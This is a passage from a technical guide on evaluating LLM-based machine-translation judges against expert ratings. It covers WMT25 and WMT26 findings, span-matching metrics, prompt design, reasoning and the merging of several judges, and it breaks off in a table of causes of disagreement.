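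Not all LLM judges were weak on segments. TASER came close to the simple measures when it had a reference. GEMBA-v2, which used a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4.1, did better than GPT-4.1, so agreement depends on more than the judge model. Coarse scores may also have hurt some judges, because tie calibration can turn a small difference into a tie but can't separate two translations that both received 95.

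Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the success of the simple measures, but they point to the unusually difficult source texts, the longer and fewer segments, and the wider choice of languages. They also tested whether some translation systems had distorted the comparison because they were trained on the metrics used to rate them. When they removed those systems, the score of COMET-22, a widely used trained metric, for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770. GPT-4.1's score fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840, and those of the simple measures barely changed.

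The simple measures also depend on a good reference. In five language pairs the human raters ranked the reference translation above every system, while in three others they ranked it in the middle or lower. When ranking systems, chrF scored 0.152 lower in the pairs with weak references, and YiSi-1 scored 0.163 lower. English to Italian and English to Maasai had no references, so these measures could not be used there. GEMBA-v2 had the best overall average on those two pairs, 0.764 for systems and 0.512 for segments. A team rating 10,000 new translations will rarely have a human reference for each, so its situation is closer to those two pairs than to the other 14.

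All these figures use the first set of human ratings, because the second arrived too late for the main analysis. Only one person rated each segment in the first set, which adds uncertainty to the figures.

The size of a difference in the judge's scores also needs checking against human ratings. At WMT25, when GPT-4.1 scored two systems 1.5 points apart, there was an 80% chance that the difference in its own scores was statistically significant. The gap had to reach 6.1 points before there was an 80% chance that the human scores also differed significantly. The corresponding figures for Command A were 0.85 and 2.8, so a three-point gain reaches the 80% threshold for human scores with Command A but not with GPT-4.1.

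### Separating error-free segments from the rest

Many teams use the judge to decide which translations they can publish without an editor. At WMT26, WMT (2026) added a task of this kind, in which each evaluator labels every segment as error-free or not. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of error-free segments that the judge labels error-free, and TN is the number of flawed segments that it labels flawed. FP is the number of flawed segments that it labels error-free, and FN is the number of error-free segments that it labels flawed. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

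Suppose 240 of the team's 400 segments are error-free, and the judge approves 200 segments, of which 170 are error-free. The judge is right on 300 segments, or 75%, and its MCC is 0.51. A judge that approved everything would be right on 60%, but its MCC would by convention be 0. The difference between the two measures matters where errors are rare. Human raters marked no errors in 73% of the English to Japanese translations at WMT25, so a judge that approved all of them would have been right on 73%.

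F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, can mislead when failures are common. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could find catastrophic translations, meaning those that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For English to Egyptian Arabic, where more than half of the translations failed because they were in the wrong variety of Arabic, Claude 4 reached an F1 of 77%. The metric that receives only the source text reached 76%, because calling every translation a failure already scores well when most of them are. F1 was more informative for English to Serbian, where Claude 4 reached 73%, the source-only metric 8%, and a second human rater 86%.

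To label a segment, the team must choose the score at which a translation passes. Like the tie threshold, this cut-off is fitted to data. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a WMT26 entry designed around this problem. They first compared prompts by the area under the ROC curve, which needs no cut-off and equals the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen error-free segment above a randomly chosen flawed one. Several prompts did about equally well by this measure. They then plotted MCC against the cut-off and preferred prompts with a broad plateau to those with a higher but narrower peak.

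They had tuned on ratings from earlier years, and WMT26 was introducing a new rating scheme, so the best cut-off was likely to shift. With a broad plateau, a small shift makes little difference. Their final judge, which uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, is cheap to run, but it returns only a score, without listing translation errors or giving reasons that an expert could check.

### Matching error spans

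If the judge does mark errors, the team can compare its spans with the experts' by precision (the share of the judge's spans that match) and recall (the share of the experts' spans that it found). Span F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose the experts mark *Kohlköpfe* (cabbages) and *Schmalz* (lard) as errors in the gardening sentence "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt". One judge marks "Alle Kohlköpfe" and "Schmalz", and another marks the whole sentence as a single error. The table gives F1 for each judge, ignoring severity.

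| Matching rule | Marks "Alle Kohlköpfe" and "Schmalz" | Marks the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: same first and last character | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overlap of at least one character, full credit | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Overlap, credit in proportion to the shared text | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Count of shared characters, without pairing spans | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Under proportional credit, the first judge's precision for "Alle Kohlköpfe" is 9/14, because 9 of the 14 characters belong to the experts' span. Averaging this with the perfect match on *Schmalz* gives a precision of 0.82. Recall is 1, so F1 is 0.90. The one-character rule gives the other judge 0.67 for an answer that would be useless to an editor. WMT25 used a version of the character count in the last row, with half credit for a correct location with the wrong severity. This count gives long errors more weight than short ones, although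 neither MQM nor ESA treats an error as worse for being longer.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested the rules by deliberately degrading the output of four judge models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B. They first lengthened every span on both sides, which made it locate the error less precisely. F1 rose under the one-character rule and fell steadily under proportional credit. Under exact match, it fell almost to zero after a small change, so that rule is too strict for a task where experts often disagree about where an error begins. The one-character rule had also favoured GPT-5.4's long spans over the further expert's marks in the English to Russian data from Popov and colleagues.

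Perrella and colleagues next deleted some of the judges' spans at random, which should lower F1. F1 did fall under micro-averaging, which pools the spans from all segments and computes F1 once, but it rose under macro-averaging, which computes F1 for each segment and then takes the mean. If the experts marked nothing in a segment, a judge that also marks nothing gets an F1 of 1, and a judge that marks even one doubtful word gets 0. In the MQM test sets that the researchers examined, between 19% and 77% of translations had no marked errors, so a judge could raise its macro-averaged F1 by marking fewer spans.

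These choices can reverse a ranking. On the MQM part of the WMT25 data, AutoLQA-4.1, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini that found about 6% of the errors, came first of 13 evaluators with macro-averaging and last with micro-averaging and proportional credit. A team that tunes its prompt for macro-averaged F1 could end up with a similar judge, with the score improving each time the instructions become more cautious. Perrella and colleagues recommend proportional credit with micro-averaging, and WMT26 adopted that combination with an adjustment for severity.

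Even with a sound rule, recall depends on how thorough the human raters were. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov and colleagues compared several sets of marks on the same translations. GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o and the trained metric xCOMET-XXL covered 81% to 85% of the errors the WMT raters marked, but only 33% to 44% of those experts found with a more detailed scheme. A team that reports recall should therefore also report how many errors per segment its experts marked.

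### Span detection at WMT25

Every automatic evaluator at WMT25 was poor at locating errors. The best official entry, GemSpanEval, is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Google fine-tuned on earlier MQM ratings. It averaged an F1 of 13.5% over 16 language pairs. AIP, which prompted OpenAI's reasoning models with demonstrations, averaged 11.6%. A second set of human marks, available for 14 pairs, scored 47.5% against the first.

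The human average makes the gap look more uniform across language pairs than it is. It includes 93% for English to Maasai and 78% for English to Egyptian Arabic, where raters often marked a whole translation as wrong. For English to Japanese, the second set of human marks scored 12.0%, against 10.1% for AIP, and for English to Chinese it scored 12.3%, against 8.9%. The median human figure over the 14 pairs was about 34%. Perrella and colleagues note that the same person may have supplied both sets of marks for some translations, which would inflate the human figure.

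They also recomputed the results for the two MQM language pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, with proportional credit and micro-averaging. Qwen3 235B scored highest, at 22.4%, using a plain prompt without demonstrations or a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a prompted judge, scored 19.9%, about the same as the two versions of GemSpanEval, a model trained for the task, which scored 20.6% and 19.8%.

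The published precision and recall figures for AIP conflict. For the same two language pairs, Lavie and colleagues report precision of 5% and 8% and recall of 26% and 42%, while Perrella and colleagues report precision of 35% and recall of 10%. The prompt told AIP to mark only errors it was confident about, which fits Perrella and colleagues' figures better. The two analyses use different formulas, but it looks as if precision and recall were swapped in one of them. A swap would not affect F1, but it would mislead a team that uses the figures to decide whether a judge marks too many or too few errors.

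To compare the judges with people more fairly, Perrella and colleagues used older test sets in which three people had rated each translation. They treated one set of MQM marks as correct and scored the other two sets and the judges against it. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Test data | Other human raters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
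| English to Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| English to German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

Human raters had a clear lead over automatic evaluators for English to German, but little or none for the other two language pairs. Proietti and colleagues had found that automatic evaluators matched or beat human raters on the same test sets when compared on scores alone. Perrella and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. If a judge misses a real error but marks a false one of the same severity elsewhere, the MQM score stays the same.

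### Agreement on explanations

A judge's explanation can agree with an expert's on the location of an error, its category, its severity and the reason why it is wrong. Suppose an expert marks *Schmalz* as a major mistranslation and comments that it means lard, while chard is *Mangold*. Four possible outputs from a judge all deduct the same five points:

| Span | Category | Severity | Stated reason | Agrees with the expert on |
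|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalz | accuracy/mistranslation | major | means lard, not chard | everything |
| Schmalz | accuracy/mistranslation | major | means kale, which the sentence already mentions | location, category, severity |
| Schmalz | fluency/register | major | too colloquial for a gardening text | location, severity |
| verpflanzt | accuracy/mistranslation | major | means watered, not transplanted | category and severity labels, for a different word |

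Correlation, MAE and pairwise accuracy can't distinguish these outputs. Span F1 separates out only the last one, in which the judge marks a correct word as an error.

For category and severity, the team can compute Cohen's kappa over the errors that both sides marked:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts and the judge each rate as major 80% of the errors that both found, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. Because kappa leaves out errors that only one side found, a judge that reports a few obvious mistakes can score well on it, so the team should read it together with recall.

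WMT provides little evidence on how well a judge identifies error categories. Categories were optional for entries at WMT26 and did not affect the results (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* confirms that the human ratings contain no categories. To test whether the judge can distinguish a wrong term from an awkward phrase, a team will need category labels from its own experts.

There is no standard formula for measuring whether the judge and the expert give the same reason for a score. A bilingual reader has to compare the expert's comment with the judge's explanation and decide whether they describe the same fault. It helps if the reader can't see the scores and sorts the judge's explanations into three groups: the same fault, a different but real fault, and a false claim. A mismatch is not always the judge's mistake, because the judge may have found something the expert missed. Another language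 model can do a first pass, as GPT-5.4 did when Popov and colleagues used it to match error marks, but a person should check a sample of its decisions.

An explanation may not show what determined the score, even if an expert accepts it. Whether it does depends partly on how the judge produces the score. If a fixed rule sets the score, as in GEMBA-MQM, every lost point can be traced to a particular error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) extends this approach by deriving the spans, the segment score and the error-free label from one merged list of errors, so the three can't contradict one another. The reader then knows how the errors led to the score, but not why the model listed them. In the second row of the table, the rule deducts five points for *Schmalz*, although the stated reason is false.

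The explanation is less closely tied to the score when the model chooses the score itself. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the score can't have contributed to it. An explanation that comes first can influence the score, but the model may still rely on something the explanation leaves out, such as how smoothly the translation reads. This is a realistic worry because the WMT25 result for the metric that received only the translation suggests that a judge could reach similar segment-level agreement without checking the meaning.

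The team can test whether an error the judge names affects the score by correcting that error. If the judge marks *Schmalz* as an error, the team replaces it with *Mangold*, changes nothing else and runs the judge again. If the score doesn't rise, the error probably had little effect on it. The team can also pair a fluent translation with an unrelated source text. The score should drop sharply if the judge compares their meanings. Scores can vary between runs, so the team needs to run the judge several times on each version.

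### WMT26

WMT26 met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. The findings paper on automated evaluation, by Lavie, Hanneman, Perrella and colleagues, gives its main conclusion in its subtitle, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", as listed in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Fine-tuned models of this kind had already done well at WMT25. GemSpanEval led in span detection, and MetricX-25, which uses a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.530 on single segments, compared with 0.489 for GPT-4.1.

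Figures from WMT25 and WMT26 are hard to compare because the evaluation changed. WMT26 covered 21 language pairs and took its human ratings from contrastive ESA. Its reference translations came from edited or automatically selected machine output, whereas professional translators wrote the WMT25 references from scratch. The planned baselines for the WMT26 scoring task included newer judge models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 (WMT, 2026).

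For error spans, the organisers gave a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one. A missed typing error therefore costs a judge less than a missed reversal of meaning, and a correct location with the wrong severity earns only part of the credit. They also converted each evaluator's errors into a score so that it could enter the scoring task:

score = 100 − 10 × (number of major errors) − 2.5 × (number of minor errors)

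The score can't fall below 0, and a single major error that covers the whole segment sets it to 0. With two major errors, the gardening sentence would score 80, but the ESA rater gave it 17. A judge that marked exactly the right two words could therefore be 63 points from the human score and still correlate highly with the raters if it ordered the other translations correctly.

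## Which parts of the prompt change the judge's ratings

A typical prompt contains instructions, definitions of error types and severities, demonstrations and an output format. Some prompts also request reasoning before the answer. Researchers have varied each of these parts in controlled comparisons and found several large effects, but many of the effects depend on the judge model or on the rest of the prompt.

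In 2024, Leiter and Eger tried more than 720 prompt templates in *PrExMe*, a study of open-source models as judges of translations and summaries. According to Popov and colleagues, the study found that seemingly unimportant details of wording and output format could change a judge's behaviour.

Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024), in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, tested six open models on eight language pairs. With OpenChat3.5 as the judge, adding a summary of the human raters' guidelines raised the correlation with human scores from 0.729 to 0.739 for Romanian to English, but lowered it from 0.400 to 0.364 for English to Chinese. Listing the words that human annotators had marked as wrong lowered the correlation for seven of the eight pairs, although it should have made the task easier. Llama-2-13B often returned no score, and with one prompt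 it left 535 of 891 English to German translations unscored.

### Instructions and demonstrations

Popov and colleagues ran their comparisons on the 600 English to Russian translations their experts had rated, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. They adapted their guidelines for experts into three versions of the instructions. The brief version has a short task description, the severity scale and the output format. The full version adds definitions of the error categories. The longest version also includes inline examples of errors in those definitions to show the boundaries between categories. These examples are fragments, unlike demonstrations, which are complete rated translations.

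Without demonstrations, the judge's span F1 was 34.2 with the brief instructions, 31.2 with the full ones and 39.3 with the full ones plus inline examples. Adding definitions alone lowered recall from 26.5 to 23.9 and precision from 48.3 to 44.7. The researchers think the definitions constrained the model too tightly, which is plausible, but they did not test this. The inline examples more than made up for the loss in finding errors, but not in ranking translations. When choosing the better of two translations by MQM score, the judge was right 59.7% of the time with the brief instructions and 56.7% with the full ones plus inline examples.

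Demonstrations helped only when their ratings were good. Only the consensus ratings consistently raised F1 when added to the longest instructions. A single expert's ratings made little difference, and WMT ratings lowered F1 to 37.0. The WMT raters had missed most errors, so their ratings probably taught the model to leave errors unmarked.

The researchers then chose demonstrations from the pool with consensus ratings so that a small set covered as many error categories and severity levels as possible. Two demonstrations covered about 85% of them and raised F1 to 44.8. The gain came from recall, which rose from 30.9 to 39.8, while precision fell from 53.8 to 51.1.

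The researchers compared the instructions again with these two demonstrations. The table gives span F1 with GPT-5.2. In the first column, the two GEMBA prompts have their original demonstrations, and the other prompts have none.

| Instructions | Before | With the two curated demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 34.2 | 45.7 | 11.5 |
| Full | 31.2 | 44.9 | 13.7 |
| Full with inline examples | 39.3 | 44.8 | 5.5 |
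| GEMBA-MQM | 27.0 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 27.3 | 34.2 | 6.9 |

The longest instructions were clearly best when the prompt had no other examples, but slightly worse than the brief ones once it had two complete demonstrations. This is probably because inline examples and demonstrations give the model much the same information about which wordings these experts count as errors and how serious they consider them. Inline examples added 8.1 points without the demonstrations and nothing with them. The definitions also added little once the demonstrations were included.

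The brief instructions lead by only 0.9 points, less than the spread among three runs with the single-expert demonstrations, which ranged from 37.5 to 40.3. The result is therefore better evidence that the long definitions had stopped helping than that brevity helps. Instructions still mattered, since both GEMBA prompts scored about eleven points lower with the same demonstrations. Part of that gap may come from a mismatch between the GEMBA prompts and the demonstrations, which followed the researchers' own rating scheme. Other judge models gained less from inline examples. Without demonstrations, adding inline examples to the full instructions raised F1 by only 1.5 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and not at all with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the two curated demonstrations then raised it by about ten points with both models.

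The number of demonstrations mattered less than their quality. When the researchers drew one, two, four or eight at random from the curated pool, five times each, average agreement hardly changed, but with a single demonstration the result depended more on which one they drew. Among the sets chosen for coverage, two demonstrations were enough; three gave an F1 of 42.9 and four gave 44.2.

A demonstration can also lead the judge to report a type of error it had been missing. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, found that GPT-4o never reported omissions in Chinese to English translations until they included one in the demonstrations. They added explanations of the error types in the same revision, so the demonstration may not be the only cause of the change.

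### Source, reference and a second translation

The texts given to the judge alongside the translation also affect its ratings, and a human reference does not always help a strong model. Zhan and colleagues gave reasoning models the source, a reference or both. QwQ 32B agreed best with the experts when it had only the source (68.3, against 66.9 with only the reference and 67.2 with both, averaged over system and segment measures). R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, did best with only the reference (61.1, against 54.9 with only the source), possibly because it is too weak to compare meaning across languages.

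Popov and colleagues put two translations of the same source into one prompt and asked for a separate report on each. Gemini 3 Flash then picked the better translation by MQM score 73.3% of the time, up from 68.0%. Its precision in marking errors rose from 49.1 to 53.7, but its recall fell from 38.9 to 32.5. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.3 points in ranking by MQM score and Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing, though both improved when they ranked by accuracy or fluency alone. The format is better suited to comparing systems than to finding every error.

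### Error types and severity

A longer list of error types makes a judge find more errors and raise more false alarms. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-as-Experts*, using Qwen3-8B on Chinese-to-English translations from WMT23. They counted individual words inside error spans, so their figures are not comparable with the span F1 above.

| Error types described in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
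|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 18.2 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| Short list | 14.8 | 65.6 | 24.2 |
| Medium list | 15.4 | 66.0 | 25.0 |
| Full list | 10.9 | 76.5 | 19.1 |

In one example, a system translated a sentence about differences between Chinese and Western culture as "the cultural context of the Midwest". With the plain prompt, the judge found 11% of the words the experts had marked in the sentence and marked no others. With the full list, it found all of them, but only 31% of the words it marked were correct. The medium list did best on this sentence, with an F1 of 82%, but did worse than no list over the whole test set.

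Xu and colleagues reached an F1 of 33.8 by choosing the list of error types separately for each translation, but this required trained classifiers, one of which also filtered out translations that were probably correct. When Qwen3-8B chose the relevant error types itself, F1 rose to 29.9 for Chinese to English but did not improve for English to German.

Judges also overuse certain labels. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) marked the error spans in advance, so GPT-4o only had to name each error's category and severity. The test set had equal numbers of major and minor errors, but the judge labelled 64% of them major and 19% minor when given the GEMBA-MQM prompt. It labelled 43% as mistranslations, although mistranslation was one of ten equally common categories.

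In another set, half of the translations were perfect, but the judge did not label any translation as free of errors. Kim suspects this happened because the severity options in the prompt did not include "no error". The test may also exaggerate the problem, because the prompt described the tags as enclosing errors, which could lead a model to report an error where there was none.

Kim then compared nine variants of the prompt. Adding definitions of the categories, examples of them, or both raised the share of perfect translations the judge recognised to at most 0.5%. Replacing the major and minor labels with a numerical severity scale raised it to between 10% and 12% when the prompt described each band of the scale, and to between 13% and 16% when it described the scale more loosely. But with one version of the looser prompt, the judge also labelled 62% of the flawed segments in the first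 test set as error-free.

Kim chose a 100-point scale with described bands and named the resulting judge RUBRIC-MQM. When it labelled an error as major, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for GEMBA-MQM. It still failed to recognise nearly nine in ten perfect translations, so it would be a poor way to decide which translations can skip an editor. On human-made reference translations, which are mostly good, its scores correlated with direct human ratings at up to 0.35, compared with 0.10 for GEMBA-MQM. The 0.35 is the best result from several combinations of judge model and scoring rule, so it somewhat overstates the agreement.

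A finer severity scale also lets researchers discard doubtful errors after the judge has marked them. With a first prompt that offered only major and minor severities, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked 3.29 errors per segment, while human annotators marked 1.59. They then revised the prompt so that the judge rated severity from 1 to 5, and a program converted levels 4 and 5 to major. When levels 1 to 3 counted as minor, the judge marked 2,428 errors and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.492 with the experts'. When the program ignored levels 1 and 2, the judge's total fell to 1,307 errors and the correlation was 0.504, though the two results are based on slightly different numbers of segments.

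Some of the discarded errors may have been real. In many of the cases that Wang and colleagues read, the model had been more sensitive than the annotators. For example, it marked an error in "The battery is working" as a translation of a Chinese sentence that means the battery is in use. Discarding such marks makes the judge agree more closely with these raters but does not necessarily make it more accurate.

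For ranking translations, the penalty weights matter less than the severity labels. Zhan and colleagues replaced the usual penalties with 3, 2 and 1 for critical, major and minor errors, and average agreement changed by about 0.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.3 for QwQ 32B. Their agreement measures compare how translations are ranked, and changing the weights mostly preserves that ranking. New weights would make a much bigger difference to a team that uses a fixed pass mark.

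### Wording, output format and the parser

The original GEMBA-MQM prompt uses the word "categories" for both error types and severities, and it shows the output format only through its demonstrations. Jawade and Wolfe (2026), in *TQLite*, tried to remove these ambiguities while changing as little else as possible. They kept the same three demonstrations and tested the result on WMT22 data for three language pairs. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy in ordering translation systems, followed by the percent accuracy on single segments with tie calibration.

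| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GEMBA-MQM | 86.1 / 54.4 | 82.1 / 53.6 | 87.2 / 54.4 | 84.7 / 51.4 |
| Reworded, free text output | 85.9 / 54.1 | 78.1 / 50.9 | 86.9 / 53.3 | 81.4 / 50.5 |
| Reworded, structured text | 84.7 / 53.2 | 78.1 / 50.9 | 84.3 / 53.2 | 77.7 / 48.9 |
| Reworded, JSON | 82.5 / 52.1 | 73.7 / 52.4 | 85.0 / 53.6 | 77.4 / 48.5 |
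| Structured text, all in one message | 84.3 / 54.2 | 82.5 / 53.4 | 84.7 / 54.4 | 76.3 / 50.0 |
| The same, with an explanation first | 83.2 / 55.3 | 75.6 / 52.5 | 86.5 / 53.2 | 80.7 / 50.1 |

All four models did worse with the reworded prompt, though a human reader would probably find it clearer. GPT-4o's score for ranking translation systems fell by only 0.3 points, while GPT-4o mini's fell by 4.0. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar difference with three GPT-4o paraphrases of the GEMBA-MQM prompt. The paraphrases hardly affected their 32-billion-parameter model but had more effect on those with 7 or 8 billion.

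Strict output formats also usually lower accuracy somewhat. Compared with free text, JSON lowered accuracy in ordering systems by 1.8 to 4.4 points for all four models. On single segments, it lowered accuracy by about two points for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 4B but raised it slightly for the other two. Structured text, which lists the errors under a heading for each severity, was less harmful than JSON for three of the four models.

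Free text has a different drawback, because a program (the parser) must find the errors in the answer before it can compute a score. Jawade and Wolfe found partial formatting errors in about 10% of GPT-4's answers to the GEMBA-MQM prompt and in 85% of Gemma 3 4B's. Small adjustments to the parser could substantially raise or lower measured agreement while the model's answers stayed the same. They give no figures for this, but a strict parser, for example, ignores an error if the model paraphrased the faulty words instead of quoting them. Under the WMT25 weights, one ignored major error raises the score by five points. Jawade and Wolfe loosened this rule in their own parser. They also chose structured text for their later work, despite its lower accuracy, because it depended less on the parser.

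Wang and colleagues could parse about 90% of the answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3 with their first full prompt, but only 70% of those from GPT-4 Turbo. If the team leaves out unparseable answers when it calculates agreement, a new prompt can appear to improve agreement just because the judge's answers on difficult segments couldn't be parsed. The team should therefore record how many answers it could not parse, and use the same parser for the old and new prompts.

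### Reasoning before the answer

Jawade and Wolfe tested requesting an explanation before the list of errors (last row of the table). On single segments, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points, but Gemma 3 27B lost 1.2. In ordering systems, GPT-4o mini lost 6.9 points, while Gemma 3 4B gained 4.4. An explanation may be useful to readers, but these results give no reason to expect it to improve scores.

Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate text without being asked to. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) gave the same GEMBA-MQM prompt to reasoning models and comparable non-reasoning models. The figures are Pearson correlations with human scores for single segments from WMT23.

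| Judge model | Reasoning | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.490 | 0.394 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.441 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 0.410 | 0.435 | 0.487 |
| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 0.471 | 0.413 | 0.491 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 0.517 | 0.404 | 0.505 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 0.577 | 0.421 | 0.568 |

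More reasoning helped o3-mini on two of the three language pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse than DeepSeek-V3 on the same two. The DeepSeek comparison is better evidence of the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI has not published how o3-mini and GPT-4o mini are related. The highest correlation for English to German, 0.590, came from Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

Zhan and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, and the reasoning models did worse in nearly half of the comparisons. The amount of reasoning was only weakly related to how hard a translation was to rate. After training on short, human-like rating steps, the models used about one thirty-fifth as much reasoning, and QwQ 32B's average agreement rose from 68.3 to 72.2.

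Jawade and Wolfe report more favourable results. OpenAI's o3 at high effort ordered systems correctly 92.3% of the time, better than any other judge they tested. On single segments it reached 56.1%, slightly below the 56.7% of the older GPT-4 with the original GEMBA-MQM prompt. Raising the effort from low to high slightly reduced segment accuracy for o1, o3 and o4-mini. That conflicts with the gains for o3-mini, though the two studies used different test data and measures of agreement. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a team with a newer model should test it with reasoning on and off instead of relying on either result.

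### Merging several judges

Instead of improving one prompt, a team can run several judges and average their scores. Jawade and Wolfe averaged three outputs from o4-mini, and segment accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.3%. Averaging one output each from o4-mini, o3 and o1 gave 57.1%, better than any of the three alone. Part of the gain may come from finer scores, since an average can separate two translations that a single run scored the same. In ranking translation systems, the three-model average reached 89.8%, lower than o3 alone.

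Error lists are harder to combine because two models can describe the same error with different boundaries, categories and severities. Popov and colleagues had another language model merge the separate reports into one. All the judges in the table below used the brief instructions and the two curated demonstrations, or adaptations of them.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
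| GPT-5.4, one call | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Separate calls for meaning and other errors, lists joined | 54.8 | 37.6 | 44.6 |
| Second call adds missed errors | 58.4 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Second call adds and edits errors | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Three runs of one model, merged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.0 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 |
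| The same three, merged by GPT-5.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Five models, merged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.6 | 42.1 | 50.3 |

Combining three different models worked best, but the choice of model for the merging step mattered as much as the choice of judges. When GPT-5.4 did the merging, F1 fell below that of a single GPT-5.4 call. Adding Grok-4 and Kimi K2 brought in more false alarms than real errors. Three runs of one model gave more than half of the total gain, so using different models accounts for only part of it. The best combination raised F1 by 3.4 points but cost about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, about twenty times the $85 for one GPT-5.4 call per segment.

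### Changes that help alone but not together

Popov and colleagues chose one part of the prompt at a time and kept the winner before moving on, because testing every combination would have been impractical. If they had not retested the instructions after adding demonstrations, they would have kept the longest version, including text that no longer helped. In a similar case from Jawade and Wolfe, putting the instructions and demonstrations into one message raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy in ordering systems by 4.4 points, which cancelled the loss from the new wording. The same change lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by another 1.5 points.

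The same change to a prompt can raise one judge model's agreement with human scores and lower another's. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had models judge translations involving African languages, with instructions in English and then in the language of the translation. The switch raised Gemma 3 27B's correlation with human scores from 0.406 to 0.455 and lowered Aya Expanse 32B's from 0.326 to 0.219. Across all their translation data, the combination of prompting method and judge model explained 1.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.7% for the prompting method by itself and 32.5% for the language. The combination's share rose to 11.4% when they left out the one dataset that contained the output of translation systems, whose quality varied between languages.

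For the team with 400 segments, a finding such as "inline examples add eight points" therefore holds only for the prompt and model that produced it. After adding demonstrations or changing the model, the team should try removing earlier additions one at a time and drop any whose removal doesn't lower agreement. The team can't realistically test every combination. Three versions of the instructions, three sets of demonstrations, three output formats and reasoning on or off already make 54 prompts, and the one that scored best on these 400 segments would probably do so partly by chance.

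## Revising the prompt from expert scores and comments

Trying 54 prompts would show the team which one agrees best with its experts, but not why the others disagree. The team can instead read the disagreements, work out what caused them and change the prompt accordingly. It can do this by hand or with an optimiser, a program that has a language model read the failures and rewrite the prompt.

### The revision loop

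The team first puts part of the expert sample aside, so that it can test the finished prompt on segments that did not influence it. It then revises the prompt on the tuning set, in rounds:

1. Run the current prompt on every segment in the tuning set and save the complete answers, including any that the parser could not read.
2. List the segments on which the judge's score is furthest from the experts'.
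3. Put the judge's explanation for each of these segments next to the expert's comment, and note in a few words why they differ.
4. Sort the notes by cause and count them.
5. Take the most common cause that a prompt can fix, and write one change that would apply to any text the judge is likely to rate.
6. Run the new prompt on the whole tuning set, with the same model, settings and parser.
7. Keep the change if agreement rises by more than it varies between runs of the same prompt, and if the segments that got worse don't reveal a new problem. Otherwise, go back to the old prompt.

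Making one change per round is slow, but if the team changes three instructions at once and agreement rises by two points, it can't tell whether one of them lowered agreement. Rerunning only the segments that the judge misrated would also mislead. An instruction to be more lenient will fix most of the segments that the judge rated too harshly, and the new errors will appear only among the segments that it used to rate correctly.

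Expert slips and strange segments collect at the top of the list of largest differences, because a very large gap often means that somebody made a mistake. A fault in the prompt may change each score by only four points but affect forty segments. The team should therefore also read a random sample of ordinary disagreements, and a few segments on which the scores match, since equal scores can come from different errors.

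### Which disagreements call for a new prompt

Only some disagreements are the prompt's fault. The table gives invented examples of four common causes.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt omits or contradicts a convention that the experts follow | The experts rate a wrong level of formality as minor, the judge as major | Change the prompt |
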